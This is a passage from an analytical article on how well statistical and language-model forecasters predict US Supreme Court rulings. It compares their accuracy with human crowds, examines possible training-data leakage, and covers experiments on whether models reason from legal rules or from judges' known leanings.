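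Stiglitz therefore simulates each case 10,000 times. In each run he draws a vote for every justice according to that justice's probability, and the case forecast is the share of runs in which a majority votes to reverse. This helps explain how a forecaster can be less accurate than another on individual votes but more accurate on case outcomes.

The votes are not independent, of course. An argument that persuades one justice often persuades others. Stiglitz allows for this with a one-factor Gaussian copula, a device that financial analysts have used to model borrowers who default together. In its simplest form, each justice *i* gets a score in each run:

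*Zᵢ* = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *eᵢ*

Here *M* is a random shock that all nine justices share, *eᵢ* is a random shock specific to each justice, and *ρ* sets how much the shared shock counts. Both shocks follow the standard bell curve. A justice votes to reverse if the score falls below a cutoff, which is set so that this happens with the probability the model gave. In the example, the chance of reversal drops from 91 percent when the votes are independent (*ρ* = 0) to 45 percent when all the randomness is shared (*ρ* = 1). The forecast for a close case can therefore depend heavily on *ρ*, which Stiglitz tuned on validation data. A single shared shock also suits a bench that moves together better than one whose liberal and conservative wings move in opposite directions.

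### The scores for OT2024

The model got 46 of 56 cases right, or 82 percent, compared with 41 for the always-reverse rule. It predicted only nine affirmances and was right about seven of them. Nine cases picked at random would include two or three affirmances on average, and the chance of seven or more is less than one in a thousand. So the model had learned something about which rulings the justices would uphold, but it missed eight of the term's fifteen affirmances.

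The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Always forecasting the base rate would score about 0.23 and 0.20, so the model reduced the error by roughly a quarter on votes and a little under a fifth on cases. Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, and forecasting tournaments use different questions. Stiglitz's description of the 0.17 as close to the scores of superforecasters, people who excel in those tournaments, is therefore a weak comparison.

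The expected calibration error was 0.058 for votes and 0.09 for cases, so the stated probabilities for votes were off by about six percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.04 on 500 votes and 0.07 on 56 cases, because the share of reversals in a small bin varies by chance. The model's calibration is therefore hard to tell from perfect, though moderate miscalibration would also be hard to detect in a test this small.

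The model was right in every case where it assigned its predicted outcome a probability of at least 75 percent. Stiglitz does not give the number of such cases, but he reports that the case probabilities fit a bell curve with a mean of 65 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points, which implies about 14 of the 56. A forecaster who is right 81 percent of the time would get all 14 right about once in twenty tries, so the model's true accuracy in these cases could be well short of 100 percent. Even so, it would help a lawyer to know which quarter of the cases the model predicts most reliably.

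The model's accuracy on individual justices ranged from 67 percent for Justice Alito to 86 percent for Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. Accuracy was this high for Jackson even though she had served only two terms before the test, which left the model far fewer of her votes to learn from.

### The affirmances it missed

Stiglitz's results by vote margin only partly fit the expectation that lopsided cases are easier to predict than close ones. They cover 54 of the 56 cases, converted here from percentages to numbers of cases, and include the crowd's record on the same ones.

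| Margin | Cases | Model: votes right | Model: cases right | Crowd: cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 20 | 20 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 6 | 5 |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 8 | 8 |
| 6–2 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 6 | 6 |
| All | 54 | | 44 | 42 |

The model predicted votes best in the 6–3 cases, many of which split the Court along its usual ideological line, and worst in the 7–2 cases. Stiglitz suggests that lopsided rulings often settle technical questions on which the justices start without firm views, or depend on a procedural point that nobody stressed in the lower court. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, for instance, the justices resolved an immigration dispute by ruling on the courts' power to hear it. The crowd had trouble with the same cases, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the cases than from either method.

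In the 5–4 cases, the model correctly predicted all six reversals but missed both affirmances, so it did as well as the always-reverse rule. Stiglitz names six unanimous affirmances and reports that the model got only one right, *Rivers v. Guerrero*. The five it missed include *TikTok v. Garland*, which upheld the law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. He thinks the model defaults to reversal, the usual outcome, when the file contains only a weak signal. That is a sensible way to maximize accuracy, but it makes the model least useful to a client who won in the lower court and wants to know whether the win will stand.

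Those five misses conflict with the table, which shows the model wrong in only three unanimous cases. But the table's total of ten errors matches Stiglitz's main results, so the mistake is more likely in the list or in how he sorted the cases by margin. If the list and the table's other rows are correct, the model got 42 of the 54 cases right, the same as the crowd.

### Why June was easy

The model was most accurate in June, at the end of the term, when the justices tend to release their most controversial decisions, which observers often assume are the hardest to settle. It got about 90 percent of the June cases right, compared with an average of 67 percent for March, April and May. Its accuracy on votes fell from December to May, then rose in June to its highest level of the term.

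Stiglitz concludes that many June cases are controversial without being legally uncertain. The justices divide along lines that appear many times in the past votes used to train the model. This fits the high score on 6–3 decisions, but the model's bias toward reversal may explain part of the contrast. Stiglitz names seven affirmances that the model missed, six of which the Court announced before June. The model would tend to score higher in a month with fewer surprise affirmances, whatever the cases were about.

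### A lead of two cases

The headline gap between the model and the crowd is six points, but it compares slightly different sets of cases. The model's score covers 56 cases, and the crowd's own tally, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, covers 55. On the 54 cases in the table, the model got 44 right (81.5 percent) and the crowd got 42 (77.8 percent).

The standard error of a success rate measures how far luck typically moves it. For a rate *p* over *n* cases it is

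√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error is 5.3 percentage points for the model and 5.7 for the crowd. Within two standard errors, the model's true accuracy could be from 71 to 92 percent and the crowd's from about 66 to 89 percent. These ranges mostly overlap.

Since both forecast the same cases, a sharper test compares them only where they disagreed. Stiglitz does not list those cases, but there must have been at least two. The evidence for the model would be strongest if there were exactly two and the model was right on both. Even that would happen by chance one time in four. If they disagreed on ten cases and the model was right on six, the evidence would be weaker still. At that rate, the model would need a two-case lead each term for about ten terms before its total lead reached two standard errors.

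OT2024 was also a poor year for the crowd, whose scores in OT2021 and OT2023 were about level with the model's 82 percent.

One term can support a stronger claim about individual experts. The 2002 experts scored 59 percent, more than four standard errors below the model. However, they forecast a different term, and did so before oral argument. A fairer comparison is with a version of the model that didn't use the transcripts. It scored 71 percent, still clearly better than the average expert.

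### What each side could see

The crowd had more information than the model, because its players could use the commentary and the calendar and revise their forecasts until the ruling. The FantasySCOTUS site also displays the crowd's current forecast, so a player with no opinion can copy it. Stiglitz warns that the comparison is therefore not strict. The model's disadvantage makes its small lead on cases more impressive and its seven-point deficit on votes less damaging.

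The best player did much better than the crowd. Players earn ten points for each correct vote, and a perfect score for OT2024 was 4,950. The winner, Kirill Muzyka, scored 4,840, or 484 of 495 votes (98 percent). Muzyka was the best of a large field and could revise predictions until the last moment, but neither fact comes close to explaining a score that high. The figure is so far above every other result for the Court that it needs checking against the votes themselves. If the figure is right, one attentive follower used the same public record to predict votes far better than the model did.

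The model may also have had a hidden advantage. Llama 3.1 came out before OT2024 began, so its training data could not have included the results, but the language models that extracted the features may have been newer. Stiglitz calls them "frontier LLMs" but doesn't name them or give their training cutoffs in either the article or its technical appendix. An extractor trained on text about a ruling might describe the stakes in a way that favors the eventual winner, even without mentioning the outcome, and this would help the Experience Model.

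Some evidence weighs against serious leakage of this kind. The TikTok ruling was among the most widely reported of the term, and the model got it wrong. The missed affirmances also cluster early in the term, even though an extractor would have been more likely to have information about early rulings than late ones.

Leakage could even have lowered the score. Any extractor recent enough to do this work was probably trained on text about many of the rulings from OT2010 to OT2023. If its descriptions of those cases contained hints of the outcome, the Experience Model would have learned to rely on hints that were less common in the test cases. Stiglitz could settle this by repeating the extraction with a model whose training data ended before October 2024.

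The surest way to keep a case's outcome from leaking into a forecast is to publish the forecast before the Court rules. An article in the National Law Review did this with three AI platforms' forecasts in *Chatrie*, because opinions and commentary soon spread into legal databases and search results. Stiglitz has done it on a larger scale, posting live forecasts for OT2025 on his research log, Reasonable Machines. His article dates from April 2026, before the term ended, and gives no score for them. The paper's summary for a mid-July conference in France, two weeks after the Court's last opinion of the term, still reports only the OT2024 results.

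The Court heard 59 cases in OT2025, so scoring the model on all of them would double the size of the test. It would also remove the doubt about the extractors, since no model could have read about rulings that did not yet exist. The standard error on the model's success rate would fall from about five points to under four, which is still too large to confirm a lead of the size seen in OT2024.

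## How accurate are general-purpose models when asked about pending Supreme Court cases?

Stiglitz trained one model to predict all nine justices, whereas an earlier experiment, *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023), used a separate model for each. Hamilton trained nine copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, each on the opinions of one justice from the bench that sat from 2010 to 2016. Each copy received the area of law and a short description of the dispute, then produced an opinion and a vote. The forecast was the majority vote, and it was right in 60 percent of 96 test cases. A single copy trained on the Court's majority opinions got 54 percent.

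Random guessing would match the accuracy of the nine copies of GPT-2 about one time in forty, so they had probably learned something. But a rule that always favored the petitioner would probably have scored higher. The case descriptions were condensed from the summary that the Court issues with each opinion, so they may have contained hints of the result. The simulated justices also cited precedents that did not exist. GPT-2 could process about 750 words at a time, while current models can read all the briefs in a case at once, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

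### Asking instead of training

Most people forecasting a ruling today would give the case file to a general-purpose language model and ask for a prediction, without training it further, rather than build nine models. A model used this way is called a prompted model, and a lawyer can get a prediction from it in a few minutes.

Blackman, who helped build the {Marshall+} algorithm, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that AI had "completely obliterated" his work. He said an AI agent's forecast would now be far more accurate than one his algorithm needed hours of preparation to produce. Justice Sotomayor told an audience at the University of Alabama's law school that the success of AI forecasts "shows we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*.

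Blackman gave no score for the AI agents, and the standard he set for them is low, because his group's algorithm correctly predicted at most one more case in October Term 2024 than always guessing reversal would have.

Amit Haim and colleagues tested several prompted general-purpose models in a 2026 typescript, *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* According to Stiglitz, the models scored between 76 and 82 percent on the cases of OT2023. The FantasySCOTUS crowd scored 83 percent that term, about one case ahead of the best model and about four ahead of the weakest. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

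The larger doubt is whether these were forecasts at all. The Court finished OT2023 on 1 July 2024, and most models available in 2026 were trained on text written after that date, which may include the opinions or news reports about them. The models missed about one case in five, so they had not memorized every outcome, but partial memory could still have raised their scores. For example, a model that would get 75 percent of cases right from the case files alone would score 79 percent if it had also memorized the outcomes of ten of the 59 cases. Comparing famous and obscure cases would help detect this, because a model is more likely to have memorized the famous ones.

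### A term the models could not have read about

The cleaner approach is to test models on a term that began after their release. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4) on every merits case the Court heard in OT2025. All four came out before the term opened, so no ruling could have been in their original training data. An outcome could still have leaked if a model was able to search the web while answering and the Court had already ruled.

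According to the abstract, dated 10 July 2026, the models predicted some aspects of the decisions with "surprising accuracy", but the usual measures made them look better than they were. This was because much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, most often in politically prominent cases that the justices resolved on narrow and often technical grounds.

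In June 2025 all nine justices rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers, because a 2005 federal statute shields the industry from most such suits. A forecaster who knew only that the case was about guns would have expected the six conservative justices to outvote the three liberals.

The expectation that the conservative justices will vote together is often correct. News From The States reports that the justices decided both the campaign finance case and the voting rights case of OT2025 by 6–3. But they ruled 5–4 that Mississippi may count mail ballots that arrive shortly after election day, and Justice Barrett, whom Trump appointed, wrote the majority opinion. A forecaster who expected the conservatives to vote together against counting the late ballots would have predicted the wrong winner.

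A 6–3 vote doesn't always divide the justices along ideological lines either. Isgur's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* compares the tariff ruling with *Trump v. Illinois*, in which the Court stopped the president from taking control of the state's National Guard. Trump lost both cases 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh voted against him in the Illinois case and for him on tariffs, Justice Gorsuch did the reverse, and the other seven voted the same way in both.

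### Why the models expect too many splits

Isgur, who edits the news site SCOTUSblog, also ran a test in which she gave "a popular AI model" the briefs from each case of OT2024. It predicted that 21 percent of the decisions would be unanimous and 42 percent would be 6–3. In fact, 42 percent were unanimous and 15 percent were 6–3. The model must therefore have wrongly predicted a 6–3 decision in at least 27 percent of the cases.

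Isgur concludes that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting the outcomes of Supreme Court cases, but her figures show only that her model predicted the vote margins badly. A forecaster who predicts a 6–3 reversal is still right about the winner if the Court reverses 9–0. Haim and colleagues provide much more favorable evidence on predicting winners, though memorized rulings may have inflated their results. Isgur's test also covered a finished term, so her model's training data may have included some of the rulings, but the model would not have got the margins so wrong if it had memorized many of them.

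She attributes this to the models repeating what commentators write. She cites research showing that media coverage of the Court used words such as "liberal", "conservative", "Democrat" and "Republican" three times as often in 2023 as in 1980. A model trained on that coverage would learn that the Court divides on party lines. Stillwell and Harrington's findings fit this account, since they saw the same tendency in models from four companies, all trained on much the same public text.

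There is another possible cause, which has nothing to do with the press. A forecaster who predicts the justices one at a time will expect too many splits even if every probability is exactly right. Take a hypothetical case in which only three results are possible:

| Possible ruling | Chance | Six conservatives | Three liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 to reverse | 45% | reverse | reverse |
| 9–0 to affirm | 15% | affirm | affirm |
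| 6–3 to reverse | 40% | reverse | affirm |
| Each justice's chance of voting to reverse | | 85% | 45% |

Suppose a case has a 60 percent chance of a unanimous ruling, and the most likely single result is a 9–0 reversal. Each liberal justice, taken alone, is still slightly more likely to affirm than to reverse. A forecaster who picks each justice's most likely vote will therefore predict a 6–3 reversal. Across a hundred such cases, this forecaster would predict a hundred 6–3 decisions, and about forty would occur.

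Scoring by votes rewards predicting too many splits. The 6–3 reversal forecast gets all nine votes right if that split occurs, six if the Court reverses unanimously and three if it affirms unanimously, for an average of 6.75 votes out of nine, or 75 percent. A forecast of a 9–0 reversal names the same winner but averages 72 percent. A forecaster who wants a high vote-level score should therefore predict the split, and readers cannot tell from the score that the forecaster misjudges how often the justices agree.

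If models predict too many split rulings because they have absorbed too much political commentary, better evidence about the justices might help. If the cause is forecasting one justice at a time, the remedy is to ask the model directly how likely a unanimous ruling is, or to simulate the votes together, as Stiglitz does. Asking about the same cases both directly and justice by justice would show which explanation matters more. If a model gives a realistic chance of unanimity when asked directly but predicts splits when asked for nine separate votes, the error comes only from how the question was put.

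### Three headline cases

People have also published AI forecasts of individual pending cases. For three of the best-known cases of OT2025, at least one AI forecast appeared between the oral argument and the ruling, and Feldman collects press readings of those arguments.

AlterNet's *'I told you so'* reported that Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, asked Google's Gemini to draft the opinion in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a dispute over a congressional map with a second majority-Black district. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published forecasts for *Chatrie v. United States* from three products for lawyers, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, LexisNexis Protégé and Harvey. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) included a forecast by the newspaper's own tool, SCOTUSbot,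 for *Trump v. Barbara*, the birthright citizenship case.

| Case | Press reading of the argument | AI forecast | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Callais* | Conservatives ready to weaken the Voting Rights Act | 6–3, conservatives in the majority | 6–3, weakening the Act |
| *Chatrie* | Court inclined to let police keep using the warrants | Reversal, by 5–4, 5–4 and 7–2 | 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search |
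| *Barbara* | Court skeptical of Trump's order | 8–1 against Trump | 6–3 against Trump |

The AI forecasts favored the right side in all three cases, and the press readings did so in two. Three cases are far too few to show which is more accurate, and each AI forecast came from a different tool, so the details are more informative than the totals.

*Callais* was the least demanding of the three. Chandler ran the forecast within about a week of the argument in October 2025, more than six months before the decision. He had already won a $1 bet with a colleague when AI correctly predicted a 6–3 ruling for the conservative side in *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 case about judges' power to block a policy nationwide. But both cases ended in the 6–3 ideological split that models predict too often. A model with that habit will look accurate whenever the Court divides that way, so Chandler's two successes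 don't show whether AI had insight into the cases or just made its usual prediction.

### Three legal products and one search

*Chatrie* was harder. Police investigating a bank robbery got a warrant for Google's data on every device within 150 meters of the bank, from half an hour before the crime to half an hour after it. Google first supplied anonymous data. The officer then chose which users to ask more about and which to identify, without going back to a judge. Of the fifteen appeals judges who heard the case, fourteen voted to allow the evidence. The court split seven to seven on whether there had been a search at all.

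The experimenters uploaded the same documents to all three products: the petition, the main brief from each side, one volume of the trial record and the argument transcript. They used the same long prompt to ask each product for a vote from each justice with reasons, a majority opinion, a separate opinion and a confidence level of high, medium or low. They ran each product once.

All three products forecast a reversal, and, as they predicted, the Court held that the police had carried out a search. They predicted that Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would side with Chatrie, and that Justices Thomas and Alito would side with the government. They differed over Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett. Two products placed both with the government, largely because they might find the warrant reasonable or excuse the officer for relying on it in good faith. The third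 predicted that both would side with Chatrie because no judge had supervised the later steps. The Court split 6–3, between the forecasts of 5–4 and 7–2.

This forecast was better than the one the Associated Press made from the same argument, but a rule of always predicting reversal would have produced it too. The agreement among the three products is weaker evidence than it seems, because legal products often run on the same few underlying models, and any of the three might have given a different answer on a second run. The experimenters called their test a practical demonstration, not a benchmark, and did not disclose which product made which forecast.

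The prompt may have made the products worse forecasters. Each was instructed to act as the justices and to rely only on the uploaded record, which does not contain the most useful single fact about a pending case, the Court's base rate of reversal. The restriction to the record also conflicted with the requirement to give reasons based on each justice's approach to legal interpretation, which a model must mostly know from other sources. A prompt that asked for the probability of each outcome and allowed general knowledge about the Court would be closer to the forecaster's task.

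### Right winner, wrong line-up

The birthright citizenship case shows how much a correct forecast can leave out. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order to deny citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof", and the administration argued that these children did not qualify. When the Court heard the case in April 2026, Trump became the first sitting president to attend a Supreme Court argument.

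Nearly everyone expected the Court to strike down the order. SCOTUSbot, which builds a "digital twin" of each justice from their votes, speeches and writings, predicted an 8–1 ruling against it. Most observers expected 7–2, according to the University of Washington. On 30 June the Court struck down the order 6–3, with Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissenting.

SCOTUSbot was right by the usual measure, case-level accuracy. It also got seven of the nine votes right if the one dissenter it predicted was among the three justices who dissented, while the typical observer probably got eight.

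The margin on the Constitution was narrower still. Only five justices, including Chief Justice Roberts, held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects these children, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, rejecting Trump’s proposed limits* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh voted against the order because it broke a federal statute, but did not agree that the Constitution forbade it. The National Constitution Center points out that Congress could try to change the statute, and that the constitutional ruling would then be in danger if one justice in the majority changed sides or left. An immigration lawyer who relied on the 8–1 forecast would have wrongly judged the question closed for a generation.

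Here the bot expected too much agreement. Stillwell and Harrington describe a tendency to expect too little, but that tendency is across many cases, and a single case can go the other way. SCOTUSbot also works differently from a model that receives a set of briefs and one question, so it may not have the same faults. Human observers made the same error to a smaller degree, which suggests that something in the argument itself was misleading. The justices may question a weak position sharply without having decided to reject every version of it.

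### A contest without a score

The Economist described two earlier versions of its bot as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings, but outsiders can't easily check that against a full record. Some of the newspaper's forecasts are also hard to score. In the dispute over Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the bot predicted that the president would lose 7–2 or 6–3. It gave no probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for that forecast.

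The bot's contribution is also hard to separate from the journalists'. The article that published the bot's forecasts included several others not credited to the bot, among them that the justices would uphold state bans on transgender athletes in women's sports and let the administration end temporary protections for migrants from Haiti and Syria. The National Constitution Center and Birle (2026), in *Trump's winning streak at Supreme Court could end as birthright decision looms*, reported that both came true. An informed reader of the news could evidently have done well on those cases.

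A direct contest between the bot and a human crowd would be more informative. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, set one up with its *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), which invited anyone to predict several of the term's most prominent cases and try to beat the language models. The contest closed on 1 July 2026, the day after the birthright ruling, but five months later its page still shows no final score.

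Even a published score would have covered an unusual set of cases, because public contests rarely include the technical statutory cases that are harder to predict. Headline cases attract the most commentary, which helps people and any model that can search the web. Many of them are also decided in June, the easiest month for Stiglitz's model.

The main human benchmark, FantasySCOTUS, may also be weakening. Blackman says that interest has faded and that he now keeps the league going mostly as a novelty, with a small group of dedicated players. He partly attributes this to the Court becoming more predictable, as new appointments have left fewer votes in doubt. The crowd's scores up to OT2024 do not obviously support this. If the crowd keeps shrinking, a model could overtake it partly because the crowd's forecasts are getting worse.

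### Newer models and the current term

The four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested all date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with more capable ones. AI forecasting in general has also improved a great deal over that period. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, which ask whether some public event will happen by a certain date. The best of these forecasters are specialized systems, but Alexander puts general-purpose models only about six months behind them. Current models may therefore do better than the OT2025 results suggest.

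The newest models may not forecast the Court as well as they forecast traditional questions. In many traditional questions, new information keeps arriving, and a system that reads more of it faster has an advantage. In a merits case, little new information becomes public after the argument. Alexander also says that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on other kinds of question.

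October Term 2026 will be a fresh test, because its rulings did not exist when the 2025 models or their first successors were trained. The Court usually decides only a handful of argued cases before the new year, so nobody can score a full set of forecasts until the middle of 2027.

OT2026 forecasts of whether the justices will agree to hear a case will be easier to score sooner. The website Supreme Court Report estimates this chance for each pending petition and updates its estimates from the Court's docket three times a day. It recently gave its top-ranked petition, a dispute over who may serve as an acting federal official, a 72 percent chance. Among petitions whose filers paid the Court's fee, 4.1 percent are granted, so always predicting refusal would be right about 96 percent of the time. A forecaster can show skill only by identifying the few petitions that succeed.

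## Do the models reason from the law or from the judges' known leanings?

A lawyer with a pending case can ask a language model what the law requires or what the court will do. The answers differ whenever judges depart from the law as written, and a model may answer the legal question even when the lawyer wanted a forecast. The prompt in the *Chatrie* experiment blurred the two questions by telling each product to act as the justices.

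### Two accounts of judging

Formalism is the view that judges decide cases by applying rules and precedents to the facts. If formalism is right, a forecaster needs only a thorough knowledge of the rules, and the forecast doesn't depend on which judges hear the case. A language model should then forecast very well, since it was trained on more law than any lawyer has read.

Early twentieth-century legal realists thought that judges also act on their views of morality and policy. Holmes had already given them a definition of the law that suits forecasters, "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Stiglitz notes that the philosopher H. L. A. Hart and others rejected this definition because people who accept a rule use it as a guide to conduct. A judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict their own vote.

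The attitudinal model, which the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth developed most fully, goes further than the realists did by holding that justices vote mainly by their policy preferences. If that is right, precedents help a forecaster only to identify the liberal side of a case, and the rest of the forecast comes from the justices' records.

Neither theory fits the Court well by itself. Formalism doesn't explain why the same six justices so often line up against the same three, and the attitudinal model doesn't explain why justices with such different politics so often rule unanimously. The attitudinal model also implies that the justices at both ends should be the easiest to predict. In Stiglitz's results, that held only on the left. The Experience Model did best on Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, the two most liberal. But for the two most conservative, it got only 70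 percent of Justice Thomas's votes right and a smaller share of Justice Alito's, compared with 77 percent for Chief Justice Roberts, who is nearer the middle.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, first circulated in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) tested which way a general-purpose model leans. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

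The appeal came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to show that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- **Precedent.** Some judges received an earlier decision holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. Others received one holding that it was necessary, which supported reversal.
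- **Sympathy.** In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war. In others he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Combining the two factors gave four versions of the case, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could take in at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the study reports. The students in the table are 91 law students who decided the same case in a study by Spamann and Klöhn.

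| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unrepentant | conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful | reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unrepentant | reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the unrepentant defendant's conviction 93 percent of the time and the remorseful defendant's 56 percent of the time. Unexpectedly, they upheld the conviction more often when precedent pointed toward reversal, which may be because there were only about eight judges per version.

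GPT-4o, by contrast, upheld the conviction 98 percent of the time when the precedent supported affirming and 76 percent when it supported reversing. The defendant's character made no significant difference. Posner and Saran call this formalist, which is fair in comparison with the judges, but a strict formalist would not have upheld the conviction so often against the precedent. They suspect that GPT-4o also had a bias toward affirming. The students followed the reversal precedent more closely than GPT-4o did.

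GPT-4o's own decisions would have been a poor forecast in the case of the remorseful defendant whose conviction the precedent supported. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the judges reversed it. The judges' explanations would not have helped a forecaster either, because they discussed precedent and the statute and never mentioned sympathy. A model that learns about judging from published opinions learns the reasons judges give, which may not include what moved them. Training on votes, as Stiglitz did, avoids part of this problem.

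Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o directly to forecast how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 (72 percent) for three versions of the case and 17 (68 percent) for the fourth, while the share of real judges who upheld it ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The average gap between the model and the judges grew slightly, from 21 to 23 percentage points. GPT-4o apparently relied on the base rate, since appeals courts uphold most convictions.

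Other instructions did little better. When told that real judges are influenced by sympathy, GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's remorse and dismissed it. When told to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction anyway and added policy reasons. Yet it predicted that five fictional judges with different philosophies, from a well-known law school puzzle, would split over the same appeal. So it had some knowledge of how philosophies affect votes but did not use it in its own decisions. Asking it to assess the ruling as a scholar did produce a sympathy effect, but the study describes the direction of that effect inconsistently.

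GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Posner and Saran reran the case on newer models. In 12 of 14 reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The average gap from the judges was about 60 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, nearly three times GPT-4o's. Gemini 3 Pro read the full documents, which may explain some of the difference, but the result does not support the idea that a model better at legal reasoning will automatically be a better forecaster. Not all the new models ignored sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout responded to it at both settings Posner and Saran tried.

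### A damages cap that judges disliked

The war crimes case was unusual, and the judges had an hour to decide it. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore repeats an experiment in which Daniel Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges an ordinary dispute. A passenger is badly hurt when her friend crashes the car, and a court values her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

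In half of the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, the judge sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

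GPT-5 picked the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either, but the judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of their cases, although the law required it in 46 percent.

A forecaster who assumed that the judges would follow the law would therefore have been right 52 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for one who ignored the law and always predicted "no cap." The "no cap" rule has an unfair advantage because it comes from looking at the results, but a forecaster could have guessed it beforehand because fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

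The law still constrained the judges in some versions of the case, and in two of the Wyoming versions every judge followed it. But when the South Dakota standard pointed to the Kansas cap, only 18 percent followed it if the injured passenger was the sympathetic party, and 33 percent if the driver was. Posner and Saran doubt that all the departures were mistakes, because a standard gives judges discretion and some may have used it properly.

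GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that current models can apply a stated rule to supplied facts without being distracted. This ability is recent, since some older models did slightly worse than the judges, and GPT-4o avoided the cap much as the judges did. But Klerman and Spamann wrote the case to have one right answer. Supreme Court cases rarely have one, so skill at applying a settled rule is less useful there.

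### Which side has the better advocate

Models show a different weakness in hard cases. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of each appeal. Twenty model set-ups then acted as the judge, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so it should have won about half the time if only the merits counted.

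The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judging model. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won more than 90 percent of the time before the most easily swayed judge and 63 percent before the least easily swayed. Legal substance played some part in this, since an advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself without one in all eight match-ups, though by small margins.

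The order of the arguments also mattered. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties' arguments and changed nothing else, the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials, and in 11 to 18 percent for the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No theory of law makes the outcome depend on whose argument comes first, so this part of the models' behavior is noise. A forecaster can reduce it by running each case in both orders and averaging the results.

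The models' sensitivity to advocacy is harder to judge, because good lawyers presumably persuade human judges as well, and the experiment had no human judges for comparison. This sensitivity may improve a model's forecasts if the justices respond to strong briefs in the same way, but otherwise the model will overestimate the chances of the side with the better-written brief.

The experiment also gives a rough test of whether a model's own decision works as a forecast. Suttle and Lillis listed the real winner first in each case file. The large models from the three companies had a clear preference in most of the 15 appeals, and it matched the real winner in only 36 to 55 percent of those. The prompt told the models to decide as a court in that jurisdiction would, and there is no sign that they could, though 15 appeals are far too few to measure accuracy.

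### Models and justices on one scale

A model's politics matter if it answers with its own view of a case. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 Supreme Court cases going back to 2006 and told 40 models to rule on each as if they were a justice. They then placed the models and the 16 justices of the period on the same scale.

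The method, an item response model, works from patterns of agreement. In its usual form, the probability that voter *i* takes the conservative side in case *j* is

Φ(*βⱼθᵢ* − *αⱼ*)

Here *θᵢ* is the voter's position on the scale, *βⱼ* measures how sharply the case divides left from right, and *αⱼ* measures how hard it is to win votes for the conservative side. Φ converts the result to a probability using the standard bell curve. Justices who often vote together end up close to each other. In a nonpolitical case, *βⱼ* is near zero, so the voter's position barely affects the prediction.

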